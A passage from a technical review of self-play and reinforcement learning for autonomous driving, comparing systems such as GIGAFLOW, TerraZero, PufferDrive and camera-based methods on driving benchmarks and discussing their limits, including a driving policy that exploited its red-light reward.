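Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple scaled this method up much further in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their system, GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 simulated worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The eight maps, based on CARLA's towns, contain 136 km of lanes. The team stretched, sheared and mirrored them to make 128 variants.

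Every 0.3 seconds, each car observes up to 20 other road users, nearby traffic lights, the shape of the road and its road distance to the next goal. It picks one of 12 actions, each combining a change in forward acceleration with one in sideways acceleration. The policy and the critic are separate networks with 3 million parameters each. Road users range from 0.8 to 7 metres in length, so the same policy also controls trucks, bicycles and pedestrians.

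The team deliberately made the traffic unreliable. A fifth of the episodes had no working traffic lights, and in the others each light changed at random. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The network did not train on these drivers' experience, but the other cars had to cope with their behavior.

Red lights in training never lasted longer than 10 seconds. Discounting reduces the value of rewards that come after a long wait, so running the light could earn more reward than waiting, even with a penalty. Short lights avoided this problem, and the team reports that the policy still waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks.

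Most driving steps are uneventful, and the critic predicts their return almost exactly. Their advantage is therefore close to zero, and training on them barely changes the policy. GIGAFLOW discards every step whose advantage is below 1% of a running average of the largest advantages. This removes about 80% of the data and raises training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second.

As the policy improved, software errors caused a growing share of the remaining incidents. Some cars "left the road" because errors in the map files created gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes. The team watched videos of collisions to find such bugs and retrained the policy repeatedly.

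A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-processor machine. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the price at under $5 per million km, so the run costs less than $8,000, not counting the cost of the many policies they trained during development.

### Scores on three benchmarks

The team tested one trained policy *zero-shot* (without further training) on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax. Its driving scores on three sets of CARLA routes were 93, 99 and 92. On nuPlan's Val14 with reactive traffic, it scored 93.8, against 92.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed and 90.6 for the later CaRL policy, which uses a progress-based reward. On Waymax it scored 99.16 on the team's own scale, on which the recorded human drives score at most 99.07.

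These are strong results for a policy trained without human driving data. But the simulators gave the policy the positions of other road users, and in CARLA these were exact. The CARLA test was also more familiar than "zero-shot" suggests, because the training maps were variants of CARLA's towns. In nuPlan, running a red light does not lower the score.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the collisions on the other two benchmarks and judged almost all of them unavoidable. There were 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Nine came from sensor noise or from scenes that began with another road user inside the car's outline. Four happened when a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car, and two when another vehicle ran a red light. There were 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and they judged five of these avoidable and the policy's fault.

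Each scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the five avoidable collisions occurred over a total of less than 4,410 km, or at best one every 880 km. The scenarios include merges and left turns across traffic, so this is not a rate for ordinary driving, but it does show how the policy performed among vehicles it did not control.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

GIGAFLOW's best-known figure is an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. The team measured it in GIGAFLOW's own simulator, where copies of the policy drove all the other vehicles. For this test, they also reduced the random errors in how the vehicles moved, let the policy act more often, and gave every driver weights that prioritized safety.

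Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and 24,800 km per crash in a study of San Francisco. The conditions are too different to conclude that the policy is safer than people, even though the comparison makes it look that way. The human drivers dealt with speeding, drunk and distracted strangers on real roads, while the simulated drivers all had the same habits and a strong incentive to avoid each other.

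The figure shows that the policy can keep dense traffic moving for a very long time without crashing, which is useful in a traffic simulator. The Waymax result is more relevant as an estimate of safety around people, though it also comes from simulation.

### PufferDrive puts self-play within reach

GIGAFLOW needs eight data-centre processors, while PufferDrive can train a policy on one. PufferDrive's simulator is written in C and runs on ordinary processor cores, and the graphics processor runs the network. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) measured PufferDrive at 320,000 steps a second on a consumer graphics card, close to the developers' own figure of 300,000, and at 745,000 on a server card.

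PufferDrive gets some of this speed by simplifying the simulation. The version that Wu and colleagues compared had one type of road user, one model of vehicle motion and no traffic signals. The Tartu team had to add limits on tyre grip because cars were taking sharp bends at impossible speeds.

### What TerraZero changed

TerraZero comes from Applied Intuition, a company that makes software for self-driving vehicles. It runs 1.3 million steps a second on one server card and 2.8 million on eight. Wu and colleagues list GIGAFLOW at 530,000 steps a second on eight cards, but that figure matches its speed without the feature that discards uninformative steps. With the feature on, GIGAFLOW reaches 1.2 million, so TerraZero's lead is about half as large as the one in their table.

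TerraZero's more important change is to the traffic. GIGAFLOW's scenes contain only self-play drivers and stationary obstacles. TerraZero adds construction zones, crashed vehicles, and road users controlled by hand-written rules, including jaywalking pedestrians and cars driven by IDM or a PDM-style planner, so the policy has to deal with drivers that are not copies of itself. Its main driving policy trains on nuPlan's maps of real cities, but it doesn't learn from how people drove there.

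This policy scored 94.19 on Val14, only 0.4 points above GIGAFLOW. Val14 is also a weak test of interaction, since Distelzweig and colleagues found that following the lane and checking for collisions is enough for a competitive score.

The gap was wider on InterPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes altered to include hazards such as accident sites and oncoming traffic during overtaking. TerraZero scored 70.87, the best rule-based planner 63.66, and a PufferDrive policy trained by Distelzweig and colleagues 42.1. Wu and colleagues credit the hazards added to TerraZero's training, which resemble InterPlan's scenes. That is plausible, but TerraZero and the PufferDrive policy also differ in their maps and rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

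Wu and colleagues also trained policies on different sets of maps, tested each policy on the other sets, and found that the source of the maps hardly mattered. A policy trained on five synthetic CARLA towns came within 0.02 of the best policy on both realism and safety, each measured from 0 to 1. In Singapore, where traffic drives on the left, a policy trained only on American streets did as well as one whose training included Singapore. Each comparison used only about 100 scenarios, and in the safety tests the other vehicles replayed recordings.

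Neither system drives quite like a person. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, GIGAFLOW scored 0.619 and TerraZero 0.632, compared with 0.722 for recorded human driving and 0.501 for vehicles that never move. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this difference from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads, because people may not be able to anticipate what the car will do.

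### The Tartu attempt

Sisask and colleagues set out to build a system like GIGAFLOW using PufferDrive, and eventually aim to drive a real car in Tartu. They trained two networks for eight to ten days each on a single B200 GPU. One used the *Deep Sets* design, which processes each nearby object separately and keeps the largest value of each feature across objects, much as GIGAFLOW does. The other was a Transformer, which can also relate the objects to one another.

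Both did far worse than GIGAFLOW on the same CARLA routes:

| Driving score | Deep Sets | Transformer | GIGAFLOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV routes | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 | 18 | 23 | 92 |

The Transformer's score was low mainly because of traffic lights and stop signs. In CARLA, it had 15 vehicle collisions and one pedestrian collision across all three sets of routes, which was broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's record. On Waymax, however, it collided in 2.2% of scenarios, compared with 4.3% for the Deep Sets policy and 0.4% for GIGAFLOW.

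The team watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the junction was empty or had no vehicle that the car needed to give way to. In another 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation. The policy had learned to avoid other cars, but it had no reason to stop at an empty junction because its reward did not penalize driving through.

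They also inspected 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and found that in about 84%, the light turned red after the car had already crossed the stop line. The Tartu simulator does not penalise this, but CARLA does if the car is not yet fully inside the junction. Such differences can greatly lower the score, since three red-light violations alone reduce a route's score to 34% of what it would otherwise be.

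The other 16% were reward hacking. The Tartu simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses reward for crossing it. Some cars avoided the penalty by using the oncoming lane to drive around the line and enter the junction on red. Sisask and colleagues suggest also penalising cars for driving through the junction itself while the light is red.

### Which traffic rules emerged

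The team then staged situations on the Tartu map to find out which rules the Transformer had learned without being taught. The car started in the wrong lane for a turn in 128 tests and changed lanes in time in all but one, though before left turns it often waited until the last three seconds.

The self-play policy did not learn who has priority. In 63 tests, a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line were due to reach the same point at the same time. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one test.

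Self-play can produce driving conventions that human drivers don't share. Two copies of a policy can avoid a collision if either one gives way, but a human driver on the main road expects the other car to wait.

Pedestrians in training followed fixed paths, and the reward had no term for letting them cross. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing, the car stopped in 39% of tests. When the pedestrian was already walking across, the car stopped in 14% of tests, passed behind them in 71%, and passed in front of them in 15%.

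### Why the comparison is not clean

The Tartu study does not refute GIGAFLOW. The team did not try to reproduce its benchmark scores, and the two systems differ in many ways at once:

| | GIGAFLOW | Tartu |
|---|---|---|
| Training map | Variants of eight CARLA-based maps | One real city, with 436 km of lanes |
| Network size | 6 million parameters | About 0.6 million in each network |
| Simulated driving | 9,500 years | 630 years (Deep Sets), 57 years (Transformer) |
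| Route information | Distance to the goal from points along the lanes | Positions of the next two waypoints |
| Car's response to steering and throttle | Policy observes it | Hidden from the policy |
| Penalty at stop signs | Paper gives conflicting accounts | None |

Some of these differences may explain particular failures. The Tartu cars left the planned route in 45% of CARLA scenarios, usually by turning the wrong way at a junction, and GIGAFLOW's fuller route information may prevent this. The Tartu cars also got stuck in tight turns, which Sisask and colleagues attribute to not having trained on CARLA's maps. Network size is a less certain explanation, because it made little difference in the team's early trials.

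GIGAFLOW's main text lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the reward in its appendix penalises only crossing a stop line at a red light. A stop-sign penalty would explain why GIGAFLOW almost never ran a stop sign while the Tartu policies often did. If no such penalty was used, GIGAFLOW learned to stop for some other reason. The difference at red lights is also puzzling, because GIGAFLOW rarely ran one and the Tartu team believes it modelled them much as GIGAFLOW did.

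### What scale bought

The best evidence that scale helps comes from GIGAFLOW's training run, where the network and reward stayed the same and only the amount of driving grew. In one test, an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion steps (90 million km), every car got through reliably. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic merge without lights, took a trillion steps.

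The exact amount of training needed to learn these skills is less certain. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gradually reduced the size of the updates to zero over the full run, so the earlier versions were unfinished. A shorter run with its own schedule might have learned the same skills sooner.

More driving does not make up for every other difference. The Tartu Deep Sets policy trained on 11 times as much simulated driving as the Transformer but collided about twice as often on Waymax.

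The variety of training maps also matters. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that, with IDM traffic, the share of tests with an at-fault collision fell from 43% for self-play policies trained on 10 maps to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000. It was 3.8% with 50,000, so the benefit had levelled off. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the rate from 29% to 17%. Eight maps were enough for GIGAFLOW, but these were large, and the team varied their shape and started cars at random places.

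TerraZero comes closest to independently confirming GIGAFLOW's result. A separate company, using its own simulator and a network of about 3.5 million parameters, matched GIGAFLOW on Val14 without human demonstrations. This supports the claim that self-play with varied rewards can produce policies that score very well on existing benchmarks. PufferDrive is less independent because Eugene Vinitsky co-authored both that paper and GIGAFLOW.

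GIGAFLOW's CARLA scores lack similar support. The Tartu policies scored far lower, and Wu and colleagues did not report driving scores on CARLA's routes. Neither team repeated the test that produced the 3 million km figure. Both teams also gave their policies perfect information about the road users they observed. Distelzweig and colleagues found that self-play policies do worse among drivers unlike those they trained with.

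## Can a policy learn from camera images?

A policy can learn to drive from camera images, but reward often trains only part of it. In most recent camera-based systems, the vision network learns mainly from labels, recorded driving or a privileged policy that has already learned to drive. The self-play policies described so far instead receive exact positions, which a real car would have to work out from its sensors.

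### Why reward alone struggles

Toromanoff and colleagues could barely train their camera networks with reward alone and needed a separately trained affordance encoder. One reason is that reward provides little information. PPO scores each action with a single number, the advantage, which is used to adjust every weight between the image and the steering. If the advantage is −2 after a bad turn, it is unclear whether the network misread the image or read it correctly and chose the wrong angle. A demonstration provides much more information. If it gives the next four seconds of driving as eight points, each with two coordinates and a heading, the network has 24 target values to learn from.

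The part of the image that matters may also be tiny. A traffic light's lamp that is 30 cm across and 50 metres away is about 1.3 pixels wide in a 434 × 252 pixel image from a front camera covering 90 degrees. One or two pixels out of 109,000 determine whether the car should stop, and the penalty for running the light doesn't indicate which ones.

Learning from such a weak signal takes a lot of driving, and rendering camera images slows the simulation. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) ran 64 copies of CARLA at once and needed about six days for 100 million steps, or roughly 190 steps a second. At that rate, the 25 billion steps used to train a recent privileged policy would take about four years.

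Memory is another limit. Four colour images of 434 × 252 pixels take up 1.3 MB, so a PPO batch of 524,288 steps would need about 690 GB. The same batch would need about 4 GB if each observation were a list of 1,848 numbers, as in PufferDrive. The simulator also uses graphics memory that the network needs. Shi and colleagues report that each copy of CARLA occupies about 6 GB and often crashes, so they ran the simulators on 32 older V100 processors and the driving network on eight H100s.

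### Copying a privileged driver

One remedy is to use reinforcement learning only to train a privileged policy, which is given exact positions and so learns well, and then train a camera policy to copy it. Zhang and colleagues did this in CARLA with Roach, published in 2021. They trained the privileged policy with PPO, and the policy that copied it used a single camera.

The teacher's quality limits what its student can learn. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, Roach's privileged driver scored far below CaRL. They also found that Roach's reward taught policies to slow down for green lights, which a student that imitated them accurately would also do.

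Copying recordings of the teacher would bring back covariate shift. *DAgger* (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, avoids this by letting the student drive:

1. The student drives in the simulator and makes its own mistakes.
2. In each state that the student reaches, the expert computes the action it would take there.
3. The algorithm adds these states and expert actions to the training data.
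4. The student trains to match the expert's actions, then drives again.

In symbols, DAgger looks for the student weights θ that minimise

E[L(π_student(o_camera; θ), π_expert(o_privileged))]

where L measures the difference between the two actions, and the average runs over states that the student itself reaches. If the student drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the expert's answer in that position is to steer back, so the training data now contains the correction. A person could not label millions of such moments, but a privileged policy can.

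DAgger is a form of imitation learning, so the student never receives a reward and does not have to discover good actions by trial and error.

### Self-play with a teacher

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) combined DAgger with self-play. Its simulator, Gigapixel, adds simple camera views to PufferDrive, which show vehicles as boxes, lane markings as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Gigapixel runs about 50,000 steps a second on one graphics processor. When the driving network is large, running and updating it takes longer than drawing the images.

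The team first used PPO to train a privileged teacher with 2.7 million parameters for 25 billion steps. The camera-based student then drove every vehicle in the scene, so each vehicle supplied training examples. To label a moment, the team copied the simulator's state and let the teacher drive in the copy for four seconds. The teacher's path became the student's target, unless the teacher crashed or left the road.

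An untrained student driving every vehicle would have caused chaos, so the teacher took most of the actions at first. The probability that the teacher acted fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 125 million steps, and after that the student always drove.

Rowe and colleagues trained a small image network with DAgger and, for comparison, with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, directly from pixels. They scored each version by taking the percentage of drives completed and subtracting the percentage with a collision and the percentage in which the car left the road. PPO needed roughly 3,000 times as many steps as DAgger to pass a score of 60.

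That figure evidently leaves out the teacher's own 25 billion steps. Counting them equally with the student's would erase the advantage, but each student step took about 250 times as long. On eight H200 processors, the teacher trained in 24 hours, while the full-size camera student needed 36 hours for just 150 million steps. At the student's speed, 25 billion steps would take 250 days, so it makes sense to do the trial and error with the small network.

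To adapt the student to real photographs, the team paired camera frames from recorded drives with Gigapixel's drawings of the same scenes. They froze the student's planning layers and trained its vision layers to produce the same internal features from a photograph as from the matching drawing. This method needs recordings with known object positions, but the student does not copy the human driver's path.

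The team tested the student in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds real streets from recordings. Its score, out of 100, combines route completion with safety and comfort. A version of the student that outputs a single path scored 33.2 when trained with self-play DAgger, 30.1 when it controlled only one car during DAgger, and 18.6 with ordinary imitation. The score fell from 33.2 to 18.5 when the team stopped matching the features of photographs and drawings, so the transfer to real images mattered as much as the teaching method.

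A stronger version, which proposes 64 paths and picks one, scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving. On average, it completed only half of a route. In the hardest scenes, where other cars behave aggressively, it scored 21.6 and the human-trained version scored 32.5. Rowe and colleagues found that it often yielded and got stuck, while the human-trained version drove fast enough to escape some of the aggressive cars. Across all scenes, its collisions happened at an average of 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the human-trained version.

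### DriveZero: a teacher trained by reward, a camera policy trained by copying

*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues at Xiaomi, 2026) also divides the work between a teacher and a student. It used PPO only for the teacher, a privileged policy called DriveRL, although its title, "End-to-End Driving Beyond Human Demonstrations", might suggest that reward trains the camera policy. DriveRL has 5.7 million parameters and learned in 196,608 parallel worlds on 96 graphics processors, starting from recorded nuPlan scenes. The training settings imply about 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving, in 21 hours. DriveRL scored 94.25 on Val14 with reactive traffic, slightly above TerraZero's 94.19.

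For each recorded frame, the team started DriveRL from the true positions and let it drive for four seconds. The camera policy, DriveZero, learned to predict the resulting path from that frame's camera images. This method needs no rendering, but DriveZero never drove during training, so it could not learn from its own mistakes as it would with DAgger.

Replacing human paths with DriveRL's did not by itself improve the planner. On the NAVSIM navtest benchmark, a small version of the planner scored 93.9 when it copied human paths and 93.6 when it copied DriveRL's. The score rose to 94.4 when it also copied DriveRL's paths towards destinations that the human had not chosen. A recording contains only the route that someone took, whereas a trained teacher can demonstrate turning left, turning right and driving straight on from the same position.

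The full-size DriveZero scored 94.8 on navtest, the same as the recorded human drivers. With 237,000 extra simulated scenes it scored 95.3, which He and colleagues describe as surpassing the human driver. The planner's lead comes from progress, where it scored 92.5 against the humans' 87.5. It scored slightly lower than the humans on avoiding collisions, with 99.2 against their 100. Navtest scores only a four-second plan from a recorded frame, and part of DriveZero learned to predict the components of this score.

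In closed-loop tests in HUGSIM, DriveZero scored 39.4 without the extra scenes and 46.6 with them. Rowe and colleagues' student, trained with DAgger, scored 38.5. The difference doesn't show that DAgger is unnecessary, because DriveZero also had a larger vision network, pretrained to reproduce the features of four existing vision models.

### RAD: reinforcement learning in rebuilt streets

Another remedy is to train the policy by imitation first, then correct it using reward. Reinforcement learning can then start from a policy that already drives tolerably well instead of from random steering.

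In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) began with 2,000 hours of human driving. They used labels to train part of the network to recognise lanes and other road users, then trained the planner to copy the human drivers. For reinforcement learning, they chose 4,305 risky moments in dense traffic and rebuilt them with *3D Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A computer can quickly draw these blobs from a new viewpoint, so the car can leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images.

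The reward consists only of penalties for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the human driver's path or pointing too far away from the path's direction. Any of these also ends the drive, partly because the images become unreliable far from the recorded path. Reinforcement learning therefore still trains the car to stay close to the human driver's path.

Such penalties are rare, so the team added hints about which way to change the action. After a collision with something ahead, training favours all the slower actions on the list, not just a different action from the one the car took. If there was an obstacle on the left, it favours steering right.

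The team also mixed PPO updates with updates that copied human driving. They tested the policies in 337 rebuilt scenes that they had kept out of training. The collision rates correspond to these numbers of scenes:

| Final stage of training | Scenes with a collision, out of 337 |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 77 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 48 |
| Four reinforcement updates for each imitation update | 30 |
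| Eight reinforcement updates for each imitation update | 42 |
| PPO without the directional hints | 84 |

Reward clearly helped, but only when combined with the hints. Without them, the car collided slightly more often than after imitation alone, which fits the idea that a rare penalty is too weak a signal for a camera policy. Gao and colleagues' headline figure is a collision rate three times lower than that of imitation methods, based on comparing RAD with VADv2, the best of three other systems. RAD's collision rate was 2.6 times lower than that of their own imitation-only policy.

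All the other road users followed their recorded paths, so RAD learned to avoid traffic that did not react to it. This is useful in an emergency but poor preparation for negotiating a merge. The team also found that the reconstructions were weaker for pedestrians, dark scenes and views that the original cameras had not covered.

### CLEAR: correcting a frozen network

Shi and colleagues started from a *vision-language-action model*, a network that combines camera images with text and outputs a driving plan. Its vision part has about 300 million parameters and its language part 500 million. They first trained it on 3.1 million examples of expert driving in CARLA, then froze both parts for reinforcement learning because updating them would have taken too much computing power.

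PPO trained only a small network that corrects the frozen model's plan. The plan gives the path's sideways offset at four fixed distances ahead and a target speed. The small network receives this plan and the frozen model's internal features, and adds a correction to each of the five numbers. If the plan is to drive straight at 8 m/s towards a stopped van, the correction might move the path 1 metre left and lower the speed by 3 m/s. A fixed controller then turns the corrected plan into steering and braking. For PPO, this controller is part of the simulated world, so training needs no formula for its response.

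The reward, taken from CaRL, was progress along the route multiplied by penalties. With InternVL3-1B, the newer of two base models, the driving score on Longest6 v2 rose from 18.4 to 39.9. The car successfully completed nine of the 36 routes (25%), while the imitation-trained model had successfully completed none. The score was still well below the 64 that CaRL reached on the same routes with privileged input.

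The gains were far smaller on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes that average 150 metres, each with one hazard. The older base model, InternVL2-1B, allows a direct comparison on both benchmarks:

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2: driving score | 13.1 | 37.4 |
| Longest6 v2: successful routes | 0% | 25% |
| Bench2Drive: driving score | 85.1 | 85.9 |
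| Bench2Drive: successful routes | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Bench2Drive: giving way | 53.3% | 69.0% |
| Bench2Drive: overtaking | 57.0% | 66.0% |
| Bench2Drive: emergency braking | 88.3% | 83.4% |
| Bench2Drive: traffic signs | 82.5% | 67.9% |

Some skills improved on Bench2Drive while others got worse. The drop on traffic signs is the largest, and the overall score hides it.

The length of the routes explains why the imitation-trained model did so badly on Longest6 v2, but not why CLEAR improved there. If 150-metre stretches were equally hard and independent of each other, a policy that succeeds on 67% of them would get through ten in a row about 2% of the time, and so would one that succeeds on 68%. The small gain on Bench2Drive therefore cannot account for the rise from 0 to 25% on Longest6 v2.

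A more plausible explanation is that CLEAR had trained on conditions similar to those in Longest6 v2. Its reinforcement learning used routes from Jaeger and colleagues, whose training covered the same towns and the same seven types of hazard as Longest6 v2. Bench2Drive draws on 15 towns, so CLEAR may have learned to handle particular hazards more than to drive better in general.

The newer model also scored higher with more training steps and larger updates. After 10 million steps, with 256 steps per update, it scored 12.7 on Longest6 v2, below the 18.4 it had reached through imitation. It scored 25.3 with 40 million steps and 1,024 per update, and 39.9 with 100 million steps and 4,096 per update. The team increased both settings together, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

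Freezing the vision network saves computing power, but it also limits what the policy can learn from reward. If the frozen features do not distinguish a red light from a green one, the policy cannot use the colour to correct the path. Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when their frozen bird's-eye encoder lost the faint marks that showed how fast other cars were moving.

### ZTRS: scoring every option

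Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ZTRS*, trained a network on recorded images without copying the human driver or simulating new images. They grouped the driving in nuPlan into 16,384 typical four-second paths. For each recorded frame, a rule-based formula scores every path on safety, progress, comfort and obeying traffic rules. The network takes the camera image as input and learns to give high probabilities to paths with high scores.

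Since ZTRS has a score for every path, it can average the policy gradient over all of them exactly instead of sampling one. The ordinary update is E[Ψ(s, a) ∇log π(a | s)], where Ψ is the path's score after adjustments. The average weights each path by its probability π, and ∇log π equals ∇π/π, so the probabilities cancel:

Σₐ π(a | s) Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)/π(a | s) = Σₐ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

Suppose the network gives equal probability to three paths that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The average score is 0.57, so one update raises the probability of the first two paths and lowers that of the third. Copying only the best path would also lower the probability of the second, though that path scores almost as well.

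On navtest, learning from all the paths scored 85.3, compared with 75.0 for learning from one sampled path at a time and 76.7 for copying the highest-scoring path. Copying the human driver scored 86.2, so removing imitation did not improve the result on ordinary recorded driving. These scores use a newer version of the metric than the navtest scores in *DriveZero*.

ZTRS did better on Navhard, a harder benchmark that includes simulated departures from the recorded drive. It scored 45.5 when limited to 8,192 paths during the test, just ahead of the best imitation-based system in the comparison, which scored 45.3. With all 16,384 paths, the same model scored 43.4. In HUGSIM, ZTRS scored 28.9 and an imitation-based system scored 28.6. These HUGSIM scores are not directly comparable with those for Gigapixel and DriveZero, because another system, LTF, scored 18.0 in Li and colleagues' test and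 23.7 in the other two.

ZTRS is also a limited form of reinforcement learning. It chooses a path and receives a score, but never encounters the situation that follows. It can learn that a path leads to a crash within four seconds, but not that changing lanes now will make a turn easier in half a minute. The network never copies the human's choice in each scene, but every path on its list comes from recorded driving.

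### Training the whole network from pixels

Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, dispute that a camera policy needs a privileged teacher. Their simulator renders simple views from each car's cameras at up to 500,000 steps a second on one H100, counting each car's steps separately. They used plain PPO to train a policy called Alberti in self-play for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km. They trained its image encoder and driving layers together from scratch, without demonstrations or a teacher.

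Their main argument is that the teacher can see things its student cannot. Suppose that a pedestrian is hidden behind one in ten parked vans. The privileged teacher brakes for that van and passes the other nine at full speed, but all ten look the same to the student. If the student is trained to minimise the absolute difference from the teacher's speed, its best choice is the median of the teacher's speeds, so it learns to pass every van at full speed. A policy trained by reward from the camera view would hit the pedestrian at one van in ten if it did the same, and could learn from those collisions to slow down for all of them. Yin and colleagues report that Alberti does slow down where its view is blocked and speeds up again once the road is clear.

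Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch is a weakness of their method. To reduce it, they gave the teacher the same coarse navigation commands as the student, but hidden road users remain a problem.

Yin and colleagues report that Alberti drives almost as well as a version with privileged input in their simulator. It does better than privileged policies on road layouts taken from real Waymo recordings, which the simulator redraws in its own style. This shows that reward can train a vision network when the network is small, the images are simple and the network trains on a great deal of driving. Rowe and colleagues objected to the resources needed to do the same with a much larger network, so their objection does not contradict this result.

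Alberti's images are plain coloured shapes without textures or lighting. Alberti has not had to recognise a pedestrian in the rain, for example, and its developers leave transfer to real camera images for future work.

### How much of each system does reward train?

| System | What reward trains | How the rest of the camera policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | The privileged teacher | By copying the teacher |
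| Gigapixel | The privileged teacher | By copying the teacher through DAgger, then adapting to photographs |
| DriveZero | The privileged teacher | By copying the teacher's paths from recorded frames |
| RAD | The image encoder and planner, together with imitation | From labels for lanes and road users, in parts that are then frozen |
| CLEAR | Corrections to the path and speed | By imitation, before the vision and language parts are frozen |
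| ZTRS | The choice among fixed paths | From a pretrained image network and predictions of the rule-based scores |
| Pictura's Alberti | The whole policy | No other training |

All seven camera policies are end-to-end when they drive, because one trained system turns images into an action or a path. The term "model-free reinforcement learning" applies to only part of most of them. In Roach, Gigapixel and DriveZero, it applies only to the teacher, which the car does not use after training. The DriveRL teacher can also run a search that predicts how nearby traffic will move and compares several actions before choosing one, in which case it is not purely model-free when it drives.

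RAD and CLEAR train the camera policy itself with model-free learning, but both first rely on imitation to make it drive acceptably. Alberti is the only paper here that uses model-free reinforcement learning to train everything from pixels to action, but its input is a drawing rather than a camera image.

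## Do the policies cope with new towns and unfamiliar traffic?

Policies usually drive worse when conditions differ from those in training, but how much worse depends on what has changed. Researchers call such a change a *distribution shift*, and three kinds matter in cities. The roads can be new, with different junctions or traffic on the other side of the road. The scene can look different because of rain, darkness or another style of traffic light. Other road users can also behave differently, for example by stopping where those in training usually kept going.

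Most benchmarks test only one or two of these shifts. The first CARLA benchmark used an unseen town and unseen weather, but the same kind of traffic. Tests of privileged policies don't cover changes in appearance. Jaeger and colleagues point out that Longest6 v2 and Val14 both allow training in the test towns, and they did not test CaRL in a new town. GIGAFLOW's zero-shot scores on nuPlan are better evidence about new roads, because it trained only on maps based on CARLA. But Val14 barely tests unfamiliar traffic, since its other vehicles only replay recordings or follow IDM.

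### New roads

Toromanoff and colleagues' Q-learner failed almost completely in an unfamiliar CARLA town with European traffic lights. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by imitation on recordings from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. The policy reached its goal in 42% of scenarios. After the team adapted it through self-play on Singapore's map, it reached its goal in more than 90%.

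NOMAD needs a lane map, speed limits and a rough traffic density, but no recordings of local drivers. A program places cars on the map and gives each a destination, and one policy drives them all. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Training also penalises the policy for departing from the Boston policy's behaviour, so that it keeps its human-like driving habits except where they would lower its reward on the new map. Its score for resemblance to recorded Singapore driving rose from 0.679 to about 0.765 on Waymo's scale from 0 to 1.

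"Success" here means getting close to the goal before the scenario ends, and scenarios last at most nine seconds. The definition does not require the car to avoid collisions, so the 90% success rate does not measure safety. The method produces a series of policies that trade off success against realism, and the engineer picks one. Measuring their realism requires recordings from the new city, which the method does not otherwise need.

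Wu and colleagues' self-play policy, by contrast, performed no worse in Singapore after training only on American streets. One possible reason is that the Boston policy had only copied recorded driving, whereas a self-play policy spends much of its training recovering from bad situations. This explanation is tentative because the two tests also differed in their traffic and scoring.

### New weather

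*Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Borhan, Raza and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make a policy more careful when its value estimates are uncertain. The system links the car to nearby vehicles, pedestrians, lights and lane markings in a graph, and gives less weight to distant or unreliable detections. During training, several critics estimate the value of each action. The situation is probably unfamiliar if their estimates differ widely, such as 2, 8 and 14 rather than 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1. When the critics disagree, the algorithm (a version of SAC) reduces its entropy bonus, so the car experiments less. To adapt the policy to another town, the method trains it to keep its actions, its weighting of road users and its levels of uncertainty similar in both places.

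Borhan and colleagues trained the policy in CARLA's Town10HD, at night, in heavy rain and dense fog, with moderate to heavy traffic. Training lasted 500,000 steps at 20 steps a second, or about seven hours of driving. In their conference slides, they report that the policy succeeded on every drive in Town05 without further training. In Town02, the fully adapted policy succeeded on 85.0% of drives, and two comparison versions succeeded on 72.1% and 80.3%.

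Several of the figures are hard to interpret. The driving score in Town02 is 214.3, although CARLA's standard driving score cannot exceed 100. The adapted policy's infraction score is listed as 0.94, but the slides' definition gives about 0.61 for its infraction rates. In the training town, the policy had no collisions, road departures or timeouts, yet 8.8% of its drives failed. The adapted policy's collision rate in Town02 is 0.005 per kilometre, compared with 0.006 for one comparison version, a difference of only one collision in 1,000 km.

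Training also included rain, fog and darkness, so these results mainly measure performance in new towns. They don't show how the method would handle unfamiliar weather.

### A benchmark with eight kinds of traffic

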